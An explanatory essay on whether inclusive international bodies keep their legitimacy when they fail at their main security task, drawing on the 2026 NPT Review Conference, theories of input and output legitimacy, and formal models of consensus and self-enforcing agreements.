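# The Legitimacy of Inclusive International Bodies That Fail at Their Main Security Task

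## What legitimacy, effectiveness and inclusiveness mean for an international body

International bodies are organisations and standing conferences through which governments take decisions together. Some, most notably the United Nations, admit nearly every state, and governments founded several of these to prevent war or to get rid of a class of weapons. Such a body has legitimacy when the people it addresses believe it has the right to exercise its authority. Wide membership and success at its task can both support that belief, but success often depends on the cooperation of a few powerful states, and admitting all the others does nothing to secure it.

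The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is an example. It has 191 parties. Most promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) commit under Article VI to pursue disarmament. The parties hold a conference every five years or so to review progress. The eleventh ended in New York on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, and was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Delegates last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

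The nine nuclear-armed states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Whatever the treaty's other 189 parties agree, the size of the world's arsenal depends mainly on the United States and Russia. The two are indispensable states, meaning that the rest cannot reach the security goal without them. Israel, India and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the conference closed that all the parties had found the process "transparent and inclusive", but she also urged them to take three consecutive failures "very seriously".

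### Belief, moral standing and audience

Political scientists use "legitimacy" in two senses. *Global Governance* (Tallberg, Bäckstrand and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether international organisations are fit for purpose, uses the sociological sense, in which an organisation is legitimate if citizens and elites believe it has a right to govern. Normative legitimacy depends on whether the organisation deserves that recognition by some moral standard. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed one that includes, among other criteria, whether feasible alternatives would do better. An arrangement can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, every government might accept an arrangement under which five states keep nuclear weapons while the others go without, and a moral critic could still call it unjust. From here on, "legitimacy" without an adjective refers to the sociological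 sense.

Legitimacy in this sense is a belief, and an international body has several audiences who may disagree about it: governments, the officials and diplomats who work in and around it, and citizens. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who chaired the 2026 conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The American delegate wondered aloud whether he had witnessed the end of the review process's relevance, while China's delegate still called the treaty a cornerstone. Russia's foreign ministry did not regard the missing document as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Geo News cites experts for the view that the treaty lives on with "diminished legitimacy", but such a claim needs to specify the audience.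 Delegates' closing speeches are weak evidence of what they believe, since each delegate has to explain the failure and has reason to blame others. Many citizens may not have noticed the conference. Tallberg and colleagues find that leaders in politics and society tend to rate international organisations as more legitimate than the general public does, so we can infer little about one group's views from the other's.

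The influential German political scientist Scharpf calls legitimacy a relational concept rather than a fixed property of a polity.

### Procedure and performance

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws two kinds of legitimacy from Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Under input legitimacy ("by the people"), members should obey decisions because those decisions express their own preferences. Under output legitimacy ("for the people"), they should obey because the decisions serve the common interest and deal with problems that nobody can solve alone. In the study of international bodies, input legitimacy becomes procedural legitimacy, which comes from who takes part and how they decide, and output legitimacy becomes performance legitimacy, which comes from what the body achieves.

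Scharpf's terms don't transfer exactly to international bodies. He was writing about democracies, where citizens can vote a government out, while the members of an international body are governments, some of them unelected. He also meant something narrower by output legitimacy than approval of results. Scharpf (2006), in *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, warns against equating it with "output satisfaction". His argument concerns institutions that will *generally* produce policies in the common interest, and a member can accept such institutions while disliking a particular result. On that reading, one failed NPT conference proves little, but three in a row under the same rules look more like a fault in the institution.

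Scharpf makes two further points in the 2006 paper that matter for security bodies. First, legitimacy leads people to comply with decisions that go against their interests, so the need for it grows with the interests at stake. A body asking a state to give up its warheads would therefore need far more legitimacy than one setting technical standards. Second, in a democracy, strength on one dimension does not fully make up for a deficit on the other. Whether the same holds among states is an empirical question. If a fair procedure can substitute for results, an inclusive body may fail for decades and keep its standing.

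Here, an inclusive body is one open to all or nearly all the states its decisions affect, on formally equal terms. This definition depends on the right to attend rather than on turnout, which is unclear for the 2026 conference. Flatoff and Kimball mention diplomats from 130 states, while the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that some 190 governments were represented. A body can also be inclusive when its members have unequal obligations. Each party could object to the conference's final document on the same terms, although the treaty imposes quite different duties on states with and without nuclear weapons.

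### Decisions, behaviour, problems

Effectiveness is how far a body changes the problem its founders created it to solve. Tallberg and colleagues break the path to that result into policy development (the body takes decisions), rule compliance (states change their behaviour) and problem solving (the problem shrinks).

An early draft of the 2026 conference's final document, for example, called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, which had expired in February 2026. Adopting that draft would have produced a decision. If the two governments had then negotiated a treaty and kept to its limits because of that decision, the conference would have changed their behaviour. It would have reduced the problem only if the new limits had made nuclear war less likely or less destructive. Negotiators dropped the call during drafting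 and then adopted nothing, so the conference did not produce even a decision.

Success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. The final draft asked the nuclear powers only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later arms control, so they could have complied in full and kept every warhead. Tallberg and colleagues argue that a high rate of compliance may reflect low ambition, and that an organisation that meets modest goals can contribute less than one that half-achieves demanding ones. The danger could also fall without the conference having any effect, if the United States and Russia agreed on new limits for unrelated reasons. Conversely, a treaty may have prevented a worse outcome. There are nine nuclear-armed states today, and a defender of the NPT can argue that there would be more without it, but nobody can check that claim by observation.

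### Majority, consensus and veto

Under majority voting, a decision passes when enough members support it, even if others object. A veto lets a particular member block a decision alone, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so every member in effect has a veto.

Scharpf thinks consensus has very strong input legitimacy, since nobody who has consented can complain of being wronged. It is weaker on output, because the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution when preferences conflict. Majority rule solves problems more efficiently, but overruling the minority has to be justified, which he thinks requires a strong sense of common identity. International practice supports the point about efficiency. Tallberg and colleagues report that organisations with majority voting take decisions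 more readily than those with a veto. They also see the European Union's move from unanimity to qualified majority voting as a key reason its output held up as it grew from 15 members to 27.

Requiring consensus can weaken a text as well as cause deadlock. In 2026 the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight, and the cuts included passages on the urgency of disarmament, no first use of nuclear weapons and the expansion of arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, even as they accused one another on other matters. However, the rule did not always favour the powerful. The large majority of states that support the treaty banning nuclear tests defeated an American attempt to delete language backing it.

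Consensus can also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. Viet told reporters that he saw there was no agreement and never asked the members to adopt the document, so no state had blocked it. The American delegate blamed Iran for holding the members hostage. The Arms Control Association pointed to the United States' insistence on keeping references to Iran's nuclear programme.

Majority voting would very likely have produced a document, but it would not have removed any warheads. The efficiency that Scharpf attributes to majority rule presupposes a state that can enforce its laws, and no conference can enforce its decisions on the United States or Russia, even after a vote of 189 to two.

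### Three kinds of apparent failure

People say that a body has failed in at least three different situations. In the simplest, members gave the body a goal that it could have achieved, and it did not. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, comes close to reading the NPT this way. He observes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and he concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. If he is right, managing the agenda differently might have produced an agreed document.

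Critics fault other bodies for missing a goal they were never given. The founders of a forum for discussion, such as the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, may want only an exchange of views. Russia's delegate made this kind of defence in New York when he said that the conference had fulfilled its mandate to review the treaty's implementation. The defence has some merit, since the duty to pursue disarmament falls on states and a review conference cannot perform it for them.

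An international body may also fail because nobody could have reached its goal. The conference opened two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Flatoff and Kimball saw no middle ground between Washington and Tehran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that the five powers resist talking seriously about disarmament, an obstacle that would outlast any one war. If they would refuse in any setting, a smaller or more expert body would have failed too.

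Scharpf similarly distinguishes governments that are unwilling to act in their citizens' interest from those that are unable to. Citizens may be equally dissatisfied with both, but only the unwilling governments have betrayed their trust. To apply this distinction to an international body, one has to ask what a feasible alternative would have achieved, and the answer is usually a guess. It also depends on the goal. The conference could perhaps have agreed on a final document in 2026, but it could not have delivered peace between the United States and Iran. An angry public or a disappointed government may not distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

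### Five signs of erosion

Erosion means a lasting loss of legitimacy. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from falling confidence and from members withdrawing, withholding money, disregarding decisions, or taking the issue to another body (forum shifting). Each of these signs can also have other causes.

Public confidence is the closest thing to a direct measure of legitimacy, but it changes over time. In the surveys that Tallberg and colleagues compile, the share of citizens with quite a lot or a great deal of confidence in the UN fell from 58% in 1994 to 46% in 2014, then partly recovered to 51% by 2019. Answers may also reflect people's general mood about institutions more than their judgement of any one of them, which is a reason to compare them with confidence in national governments.

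Withdrawal is an ambiguous sign that a body has lost legitimacy. A government that fears its neighbour might leave a disarmament treaty because the obligation has become too dangerous to keep, even if it has never doubted the treaty's authority. A government can also stay in a body it despises to keep a seat, a platform or the power to obstruct. The American delegate called the outcome in New York "disgraceful and embarrassing", and Iran accused Washington of misusing the conference, yet both countries remained in the treaty, and the parties agreed to meet again in 2031. One member's exit also doesn't show what the others think. According to Tallberg and colleagues, Britain's departure from the European Union seems, if anything, to have strengthened trust in the EU among the states that stayed.

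Funding is difficult to interpret because it doesn't show donors' motives. A finance ministry may cut a contribution because its own budget is short. A donor that has lost faith in an organisation may still fund particular projects it can control, so total income can hold steady while belief in the organisation declines.

States that disregard an international body's decisions may seem to reject its authority when they are in fact unable to comply. Of 763 loan agreements that the International Monetary Fund concluded between 1980 and 2015, 512 had compliance problems serious enough to suspend the programme, and most of the non-compliance occurred in low-income countries. Some of those governments may have rejected the Fund's authority, and others were probably unable to do what they had promised. High compliance may not show that states accept a body's authority either, if its rules require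 little of them.

Forum shifting is perhaps the hardest to interpret. On the day before the 2026 conference closed, the United States, France and the United Kingdom urged all five nuclear-weapon states to hold talks on strategic stability among themselves. This could be read as an attempt to move disarmament out of a forum where 191 states have a say, or equally as a call for the five to start doing what Article VI requires of them in the only format where that could happen. China had already dismissed a similar American proposal as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others.

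The case that legitimacy has eroded is therefore strong only when several signs point the same way, persist for years and appear in more than one audience. A lack of protest doesn't prove that legitimacy is intact either. Among 32 organisations that Tallberg and colleagues tracked from 1985 to 2020, the ten that faced no significant public protest tended to have limited power, so people may not have thought them worth protesting against.

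### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theorists can explain how failure might damage belief in a body's legitimacy, and when it should not, but they cannot say how often either happens. From explicit assumptions about what states want, formal modellers can derive how the number of members and the decision rule affect the agreement states reach, but not what anyone will think of the body afterwards.

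Researchers use surveys to measure whether people believe an organisation is legitimate. An ordinary poll shows who has confidence in the organisation and whether that changes. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary what respondents read about a body's procedures or results, so they can attribute differences in answers to that information. However, respondents are reacting to a short text rather than to years of watching a real organisation. Comparisons across many organisations include actual withdrawals, budgets and protests, but organisations that perform badly also differ from the others in many other ways, which makes the effect of performance hard to isolate.

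Histories of single bodies, from the League of Nations to the Security Council, let historians see whether a body failed before or after it lost legitimacy, and what governments said in private at the time. But there are few such cases, and great wars interrupted several of them. AI forums have the shortest record, so a loss of legitimacy that takes decades would not yet be visible.

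## Theories of how failure affects legitimacy

The argument that failure costs an international body its legitimacy needs five premises:

1. Audiences grant the body authority partly in return for results.
2. They notice when it fails.
3. They blame the body rather than its members.
4. Fair procedure does not make up for the failure.
5. When they stop believing in the body, they stop supporting it.

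All five must hold for the same audience. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding and they were independent, the whole argument would have about one chance in three. They are unlikely to be independent, however, and people who are more likely to notice a failure are less likely to blame the body for it. A diplomat who follows a conference closely enough to see it fail also knows which delegation refused to agree, while a citizen who would simply blame "the UN" may never have heard of the conference.

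### Objections to the five premises

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) support the idea that authority depends on results. They hold that international bodies are justified mainly, and perhaps only, by providing benefits nobody could get otherwise. A critic could reply that this describes usefulness rather than legitimacy. On Buchanan and Keohane's own account, people who accept a body's authority have a "content-independent" reason to follow its rules, meaning one that holds whatever they think of a particular rule, like the reason a club member has after agreeing to follow the club's rules. If people's support ends as soon as the benefits do, they arguably never accepted the body's authority. The idea that authority depends on results can still be defended in the weaker form that Scharpf's account allows, in which people judge a body by what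 it generally produces rather than by a single result.

Audiences do not always notice failure. Lenz and Viola (2017), in *Legitimacy and institutional change in international organisations*, quote the organisation theorist Mark Suchman's observation that an organisation can depart dramatically from what society expects and keep its legitimacy because the divergence "goes unnoticed". Their example is global financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. The bodies in charge were neither transparent nor representative, but few people questioned them because the subject was too technical for political debate. A war is much harder to miss than a failure to reduce a standing danger, such as large nuclear arsenals, which may produce no event for anyone to notice.

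The French thinker Raymond Aron made the strongest case against blaming the body in *Limits to the Powers of the United Nations* (1954). He argued that people who blame the UN's impotence on the veto "confuse the symptom with the disease", since legal texts cannot change how states behave. An audience that agrees with Aron will blame the governments, but that may not help the body much. Aron also concluded that the UN was not, and could not be, an essential instrument of security, so the same audience could consider the body blameless and still see no reason to bring it anything important.

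Jens Steffek's 2023 review of the evidence, *Triangulating the legitimacy of international organizations*, finds that citizens expect both fair procedures and balanced outcomes from international politics. Public arguments about these bodies also concern democratic standards as well as performance. People who want both fair procedures and balanced outcomes may or may not accept more of one in place of the other, and researchers have tested this in survey experiments. They may be less willing to do so in security than in other areas, because an equal voice in a disarmament conference, though valuable, does not protect a small state from missiles.

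A loss of belief in an international body's legitimacy may not lead to a loss of support for it. Steffek calls the link between public protest against international organisations and their tarnished legitimacy plausible but still "a conjecture". Governments also have other reasons to stay. Buchanan and Keohane note that a state has to belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) to take part effectively in the world economy, so a weak state's membership is hardly voluntary. Few security forums put such pressure on states to belong, but attending one is only a small burden, so a disillusioned government has little to gain by leaving.

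When members stop believing that a body is legitimate, the effects may appear only later. Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on moral reasons can be more stable than support based on self-interest, because interests change with circumstances. A body that has lost its morally based support could therefore keep all its members for years, then lose several quickly when their interests change.

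### Whether a failing body deserves its authority

Whether an audience is right to turn against a failing body is a question of normative legitimacy, and Buchanan and Keohane offer a detailed standard for answering it. They wanted a test that people who disagree about global justice could share. Governments often agree that they need some institution for trade or security but disagree about which. If each supported only the one it thought fully just, they would end up with none.

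Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane reject state consent as the test of legitimacy. They argue that many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. On their view, an inclusive body does not earn the right to rule just by having nearly every government as a member. They replace consent with three criteria.

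To be minimally morally acceptable, a body must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. A body that merely fails to prevent a war has not violated anyone's rights in this sense. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The warning applies less to critics of a body whose founders explicitly assigned it the duty, as the UN Charter did by giving the Security Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining peace.

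Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard of comparative benefit, a body has a weaker claim to rule if it cannot effectively perform the functions its supporters invoke to justify it. The claim is in doubt when a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better and could be adopted without too much difficulty or disruption. Buchanan and Keohane do not demand the best possible institution, and they count stability as a virtue. But a body that stays ineffective when it could improve gives people reason to think its leaders are incompetent or not serious about its purpose. They cite the UN Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003 and whose inclusion of notorious abusers as members had discredited it.

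The institutional integrity theory holds that a body's legitimacy is in serious doubt when its performance departs egregiously from its own procedures or major goals. The main example is Oil-for-Food, the UN programme that let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. On this view, the most damning charge was that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own rules on accountability.

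The criterion of integrity bears most directly on a security body that keeps failing. Buchanan and Keohane presume a body illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine the goals it gives as its reason for existing. They say it would count against the Security Council's legitimacy if its way of making decisions left it unable to stop large-scale violations of basic rights. The same reasoning would apply to a disarmament conference that requires consensus from states that never intend to disarm. But Aron's objection applies here too, because a rule undermines a goal only if another rule would have served it better, and a majority vote would not bind the nuclear powers either.

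Much therefore depends on the available alternatives. A disarmament conference that has produced nothing for twenty years does badly on comparative benefit if the nuclear powers would negotiate seriously in another format that was easy to set up. Its defenders then need to explain why anyone should still defer to it. If those powers would refuse to do so in any format, no alternative would do better, though the conference still cannot do the job that justified it.

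Buchanan and Keohane make some allowance for an inclusive body that fails at its main security task. They treat their criteria for legitimacy as presumptions, and a body's claim is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. A body that fails one or two might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if it has the resources and political will to correct the fault. A body that its most powerful members have blocked for decades may well meet the first two conditions but will struggle to meet the third, so their theory supports it less than its defenders might hope.

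The full standard also requires the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and enough openness for outsiders to judge whether a body is effective and to challenge its goals. If the body withholds the information they need, outsiders may assume the worst. The standard addresses institutions that issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them, not forums that only host discussion.

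Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, argues that output legitimacy depends on whether results serve the public interest, which for an international body means the interest of the global public. He rejects the widespread view that it is the same as effectiveness or efficiency. To serve the global public, the body must keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and make well-informed decisions. If the nuclear powers quickly agreed on a treaty that secured their own position and left everyone else exposed, their negotiations would be efficient, but on Steffek's view the treaty would have little output legitimacy. A forum that blocked the treaty would have served the public better, even if it produced no agreement of its own.

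Steffek's account nonetheless counts against most failing security bodies, because they have not kept the powerful in check. He also doubts that more participation always helps. In an earlier working paper, *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations* (2014), he warned that some ways of improving democratic input could strengthen powerful nations over weaker ones and organised industry lobbies over other interests. Shielding a body from those pressures may produce better decisions, but officials may then impose their own idea of what citizens want. This problem is acute in security, where governments disagree about what the public interest is. Some believe that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace and others believe that it endangers everyone, so they would not agree on which results count as success.

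### Reasons a body might survive failure

Doubts about the UN's future are almost as old as the organisation. *The UN Security Council*, a 1958 article in the journal *International Organization*, described the UN as most conspicuously unsuccessful at what was meant to be its main responsibility. It reported that many people were asking whether the Council would become "an atrophied organ" like the human appendix.

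The political scientist Inis Claude argued in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966) that governments had come to regard and use the UN as a "dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of states' claims, policies and actions. A new state wants recognition, and a government that sends troops abroad wants others to accept that it was right to do so. The UN can provide both even when it fails to prevent wars.

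Brewer (1972), in *Collective Legitimization in International Organizations Concept and Practice*, argued that, other things being equal, approval from a larger membership carries more weight because it appears to rest on a wider moral consensus. He presented this link as a supposition and did not measure it. The spread of influence within the organisation also matters. He thought the Organization of American States and the Warsaw Treaty Organization had little capacity to confer legitimacy because people saw each as dominated by one country. The UN's capacity, by contrast, had grown significantly since a large group of new members joined in 1955.

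Brewer does report that the UN's legitimacy varied by function. Its role in collective security (joint action by members against an aggressor) had apparently fallen into disrepute, while economic assistance and decolonisation had gained legitimacy. Egypt and India, which at first regarded the Charter as a conspiracy to preserve white rule, later expected more and more anti-colonial action from the UN. A body can therefore lose legitimacy in its main task and gain it in others, and a question about confidence in "the UN" would not capture the difference. Brewer also cites evidence that the UN's security role lost legitimacy because the UN supported the American intervention in Korea. If so, the damage came from something the UN did rather than from a failure to act, which does not fit the erosion argument well.

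Ian Hurd applied a similar idea to the Security Council. In his account, the Council's power is largely symbolic and depends on other governments' belief in its authority. Governments campaign for temporary seats that carry no veto and seek the Council's endorsement of their military operations, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought its approval meant nothing. Even a government that defies a resolution may treat the Council's principles as authoritative by arguing that the Council has misapplied them.

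Erik Voeten explained the same behaviour without assuming that anyone believes in the Council's moral authority. He described the Council as a focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. Two people who have lost each other in a city may both go to the main station, even if neither thinks it a particularly good place to meet. Governments likewise need a shared sense of when a powerful state has gone too far in using force. A Council vote can provide this if enough governments expect the others to treat it as the limit. On this account, the Council does not need fair procedures or a good record to keep its role.

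Voeten's account therefore explains why governments might keep heeding the Council after it fails, but this is not legitimacy in the sense of belief in a right to rule. It also allows for this deference to end more abruptly than Hurd's account does. Governments that sincerely believe in the Council might forgive many of its failures, whereas those that heed it only because others do could all stop at about the same time.

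In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued more generally that many organisations survive by having the structures society expects of them, whether or not those structures are effective. Such organisations separate their formal arrangements from their daily activity and avoid close inspection of results. A school, for example, earns recognition by having certified teachers and an approved curriculum, and few people check how much each class has learned. An international body with a plenary, a secretariat and annual reports might keep its standing in the same way. But Meyer and Rowan were not writing about security, where a war can expose poor results even if nobody inspects them. Their theory fits best where failure is slow and difficult to measure. It also describes how a body could become a zombie organisation, which keeps meeting and paying its staff without making progress.

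### The congruence model and the cognitive critique

Lenz and Viola argue that most research on legitimacy contains an unstated theory of change, which they call the congruence model. In this model, people regard a body as legitimate when its procedures, purpose and performance match their values. When they see a mismatch, legitimacy falls, support weakens, and policymakers come under pressure to reform the body until it fits those values again.

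A mismatch between an institution and prevailing norms can begin with a change in either. European governments repeatedly reformed the EU to make it more efficient until its procedures no longer matched democratic norms, and they intended the Lisbon Treaty partly to correct this. In other cases the norms changed: as people came to expect more democratic participation, international organisations opened up to civil society groups. The erosion argument is a version of this model in which the mismatch lies in performance. In this model, however, a mismatch leads to reform rather than decline, and reform may be impossible if it needs the agreement of the states that benefit from the existing rules.

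Lenz and Viola see three weaknesses in the model. First, it cannot easily explain why legitimacy can deepen or fade while the match stays the same. They suggest that the UN has lost surprisingly little legitimacy for the size of its mismatch because it had built up a reserve over the years. Second, the model treats each organisation in isolation, although crises spread from one to another. Protests against the International Monetary Fund after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 were followed by protests at the WTO's meeting in Seattle in 1999 and at meetings of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank in 2000. Third, the model does not specify how large a mismatch people will tolerate or which reform will satisfy them. Regional organisations have responded to complaints about democracy by creating parliaments, while many people regard a parliament for the UN as a radical idea.

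Their remedy is to take account of how people form judgements. Psychologists have found that people rely on mental shortcuts, compare things with familiar examples rather than with an ideal, and hold on to first impressions. They revise a settled view mainly when contrary information is strong, striking and quick to arrive. Applied to international bodies, this gives five propositions:

- Established organisations enjoy a "legitimacy dividend", while new ones suffer from being unfamiliar.
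- People more readily accept an organisation that resembles those they already know.
- A crisis in a prominent organisation lowers the standing of related ones.
- Judgements change more when an organisation becomes the subject of political dispute.
- Officials can protect an organisation by stressing its age or its mission and playing down what it does badly.

The EU illustrates how dispute affects legitimacy. For about 25 years, citizens let political elites run European integration with little scrutiny. That ended with the Maastricht Treaty, and the public came to see the EU as less legitimate even though, according to Lenz and Viola, the mismatch between its institutions and democratic values stayed constant or even shrank. They also cite the UN's seventieth-anniversary campaign as an example of officials managing perceptions, because it emphasised the organisation's mission rather than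 its procedures or effectiveness.

The critique makes long survival after failure much less puzzling, but Lenz and Viola do not test it. They assume that shortcuts found in experiments on individuals also shape collective judgements, and they acknowledge that nobody has studied which organisations people use as their standard of comparison. Citizens probably do judge distant bodies this way, but diplomats who spend years in the same negotiating room have more information and more reason to use it. The theory may also fit any outcome, since lasting confidence can be attributed to slow updating and a collapse to people having reached their threshold. To avoid this, researchers would have to say in advance what kind of event should change people's minds.

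### Where the predictions differ

The table sets what the erosion argument implies against what the theories of survival imply, taking the cognitive critique as one of the latter.

| What to observe | If failure erodes legitimacy | If bodies can survive failure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence over time | It falls further with each repeated failure | It stays steady for long periods and may then drop suddenly after a crisis or a public dispute |
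| Old and new bodies with equally poor records | Both lose about as much | The older body loses less |
| Other uses of the body | Governments lose interest in its seats and its approval | Governments keep seeking both, even while doubting that it can deliver security |
| Related bodies | Each one's standing follows its own record | A crisis in a prominent body harms others whose records have not changed |
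| Response to criticism | Members change the rules that prevented results, or move the issue elsewhere | Members copy familiar structures, and officials change how they present the body |

Full attendance and a stable budget can continue whether or not governments still regard a body as legitimate. Whether they make sacrifices for its approval is more informative. If a government delays a military operation to seek a Council vote, or gives up an advantage to obtain one, it evidently still values the Council's judgement, either because it believes the Council is legitimate or because it expects others to care.

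Hurd's account, based on belief, and Voeten's, based on expectation, should predict different behaviour when one major power openly ignores the body and suffers no penalty. If Hurd is right, other governments would still treat the body's decisions as binding and would condemn the breach. In Voeten's account, their behaviour would depend on what they now expected of each other, and a few prominent defections could end the body's role.

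## Models of how wide membership affects agreement

When an inclusive body fails, critics often say that too many governments had to agree. If they are right, a smaller body could do better, and the existing one has a weaker claim to authority by Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Changing the membership would not help, however, if the cause is a conflict among a few powerful states. Formal modellers can separate these explanations because they can vary the number of members while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with a real conference.

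### The arithmetic of consensus

Suppose each member of a body accepts a proposed text with probability 0.98, independently of the others. Under a consensus rule, a body of *n* members then agrees with probability 0.98^*n*. This is about 74% for 15 members, 27% for 65 (the size of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva) and 2% for the 193 members of the UN.

Voting researchers use a related measure called "passage probability". CEPS (2009), a Brussels think tank, describes it for the Council of the European Union, where member governments vote on laws. A computer lists every possible combination of yes and no votes, about 134 million for 27 states, and calculates the share that would pass a proposal. This treats each state as equally likely to vote yes or no. Under a unanimity rule, only one combination would pass.

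Real governments agree far more often than this. Contested votes in the Council are rare, and Häge (2013) finds that the entry of Central and Eastern European states did not make them more common. He argues that consensus emerges more or less by coincidence as governments build coalitions. But agreement is easier in the Council than in a consensus body, because the Council mainly decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population (Ehin, 2025, *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*). A government that expects to lose such a vote has little reason to hold out, whereas in a consensus body it can block the decision.

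The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the arithmetic. Allies consult each other, and small states often follow a regional group. If the UN's 193 members acted as ten blocs, each accepting with probability 0.98, they would all agree about 82% of the time. The probability of acceptance isn't fixed either, since negotiators rewrite a text to meet objections. They have three main ways to win over a reluctant government:

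- **Side payments.** If an agreement is worth 1 to each of 192 states and costs the last one 20, the others can pay it 20 and still share a gain of 172.
- **Package deals.** A state that loses on one issue may accept the whole package because it gains on another.
- **Group pressure.** Few governments want to be the only one objecting. If pressure raised each state's probability of accepting from 0.98 to 0.999, all 193 would agree about 82% of the time.

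The result therefore depends heavily on the difference between 0.98 and 0.999, which nobody could measure. Payments and group pressure also have limits as remedies. A government that expects payment for its consent has a reason to exaggerate its objections, and a larger body contains more governments that might do this. Group pressure works best on states that need the others' goodwill, and the most powerful states usually need it least.

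### When one state is indispensable

Suppose that one indispensable state accepts with probability 0.3 and that all the others would accept anything. The chance of agreement is then 30% whether the body has 193 members or two. If the others each accept with probability 0.98, cutting the membership from 193 to two raises the chance from 0.6% to 29%, but no further change to the other members can raise it above 30%. Leaving out the reluctant state would make agreement easier, but the agreement could not achieve the security goal.

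If two such states decide independently, the ceiling falls to 9%. Rivals may do even worse, because one often dislikes a draft that the other likes. If each would accept half of all possible texts, but never the same ones, they will never agree, even though each looks fairly accommodating on its own.

Two states can also deadlock over an agreement that both want. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) modelled cooperation in two phases, in which states first bargain over the terms and then have to keep to them. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more readily when they care about the long term, since cheating today puts future benefits at risk. Fearon found that caring about the long term also gives states a reason to bargain harder, because they will live with the terms for longer. For example, a state might choose between accepting benefits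 worth 4 a year now and holding out for a year to get 6 a year afterwards. Holding out gives it less over two years (6 against 8) but more over thirty (174 against 120). Security treaties are often meant to be permanent, so a long deadlock between two members may have nothing to do with the others.

### Barrett's self-enforcing agreement

Even when no state objects to a text, states may prefer to let others do the work, and no authority can make them contribute. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, notes that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear or bear a penalty. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving.

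Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) works out how many states can sustain such an agreement. Its model applies to goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as an intact ozone layer. Each contribution gives a benefit of *d* to every contributor and *b* to every non-contributor, and each contributor bears a cost of *c*. If *z* states contribute, each contributor receives *dz* − *c* and each non-contributor receives *bz*. In the simplest case, *b* and *d* are equal.

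Suppose a state that contributes gives up 10 units, and each contribution gives every state 3 units, including the contributor. A state that contributes alone loses 7, so none does. Now suppose several states sign a treaty and decide together. Three signatories would each receive 9 and give up 10, so they would rather do nothing. Four would each receive 12 and give up 10, for a net gain of 2. The treaty holds because if any of the four left, the other three would stop contributing, and the state that left would get nothing.

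A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 for free by staying out and would get only 5 by joining (15 minus its cost of 10). A treaty with five members would not last, because any member could leave knowing that the other four would carry on. In general, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*d*.

In a world of 193 states, four contribute and the other 189 benefit without contributing. The total gain is 2,276, about 2% of the 109,817 that the states would gain if all of them contributed. Wide membership adds free riders but does not cause this shortfall, because four states would still contribute if only ten existed or if the other 183 were told to stay away.

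In theory, members could punish free riders more severely by threatening to end cooperation for good, but Barrett argues that nobody would believe the threat, because governments can always renegotiate. In a version of the model with repeated rounds, a state that cheats must make amends by contributing for one round while the others do not. In a four-member treaty, each of the others gets 3 from that lone contribution, more than the 2 it gets from normal cooperation, so they are willing to carry out the punishment. With five members, normal cooperation gives each of them 5, so they would rather forgive the cheat immediately, and the limit is again four members.

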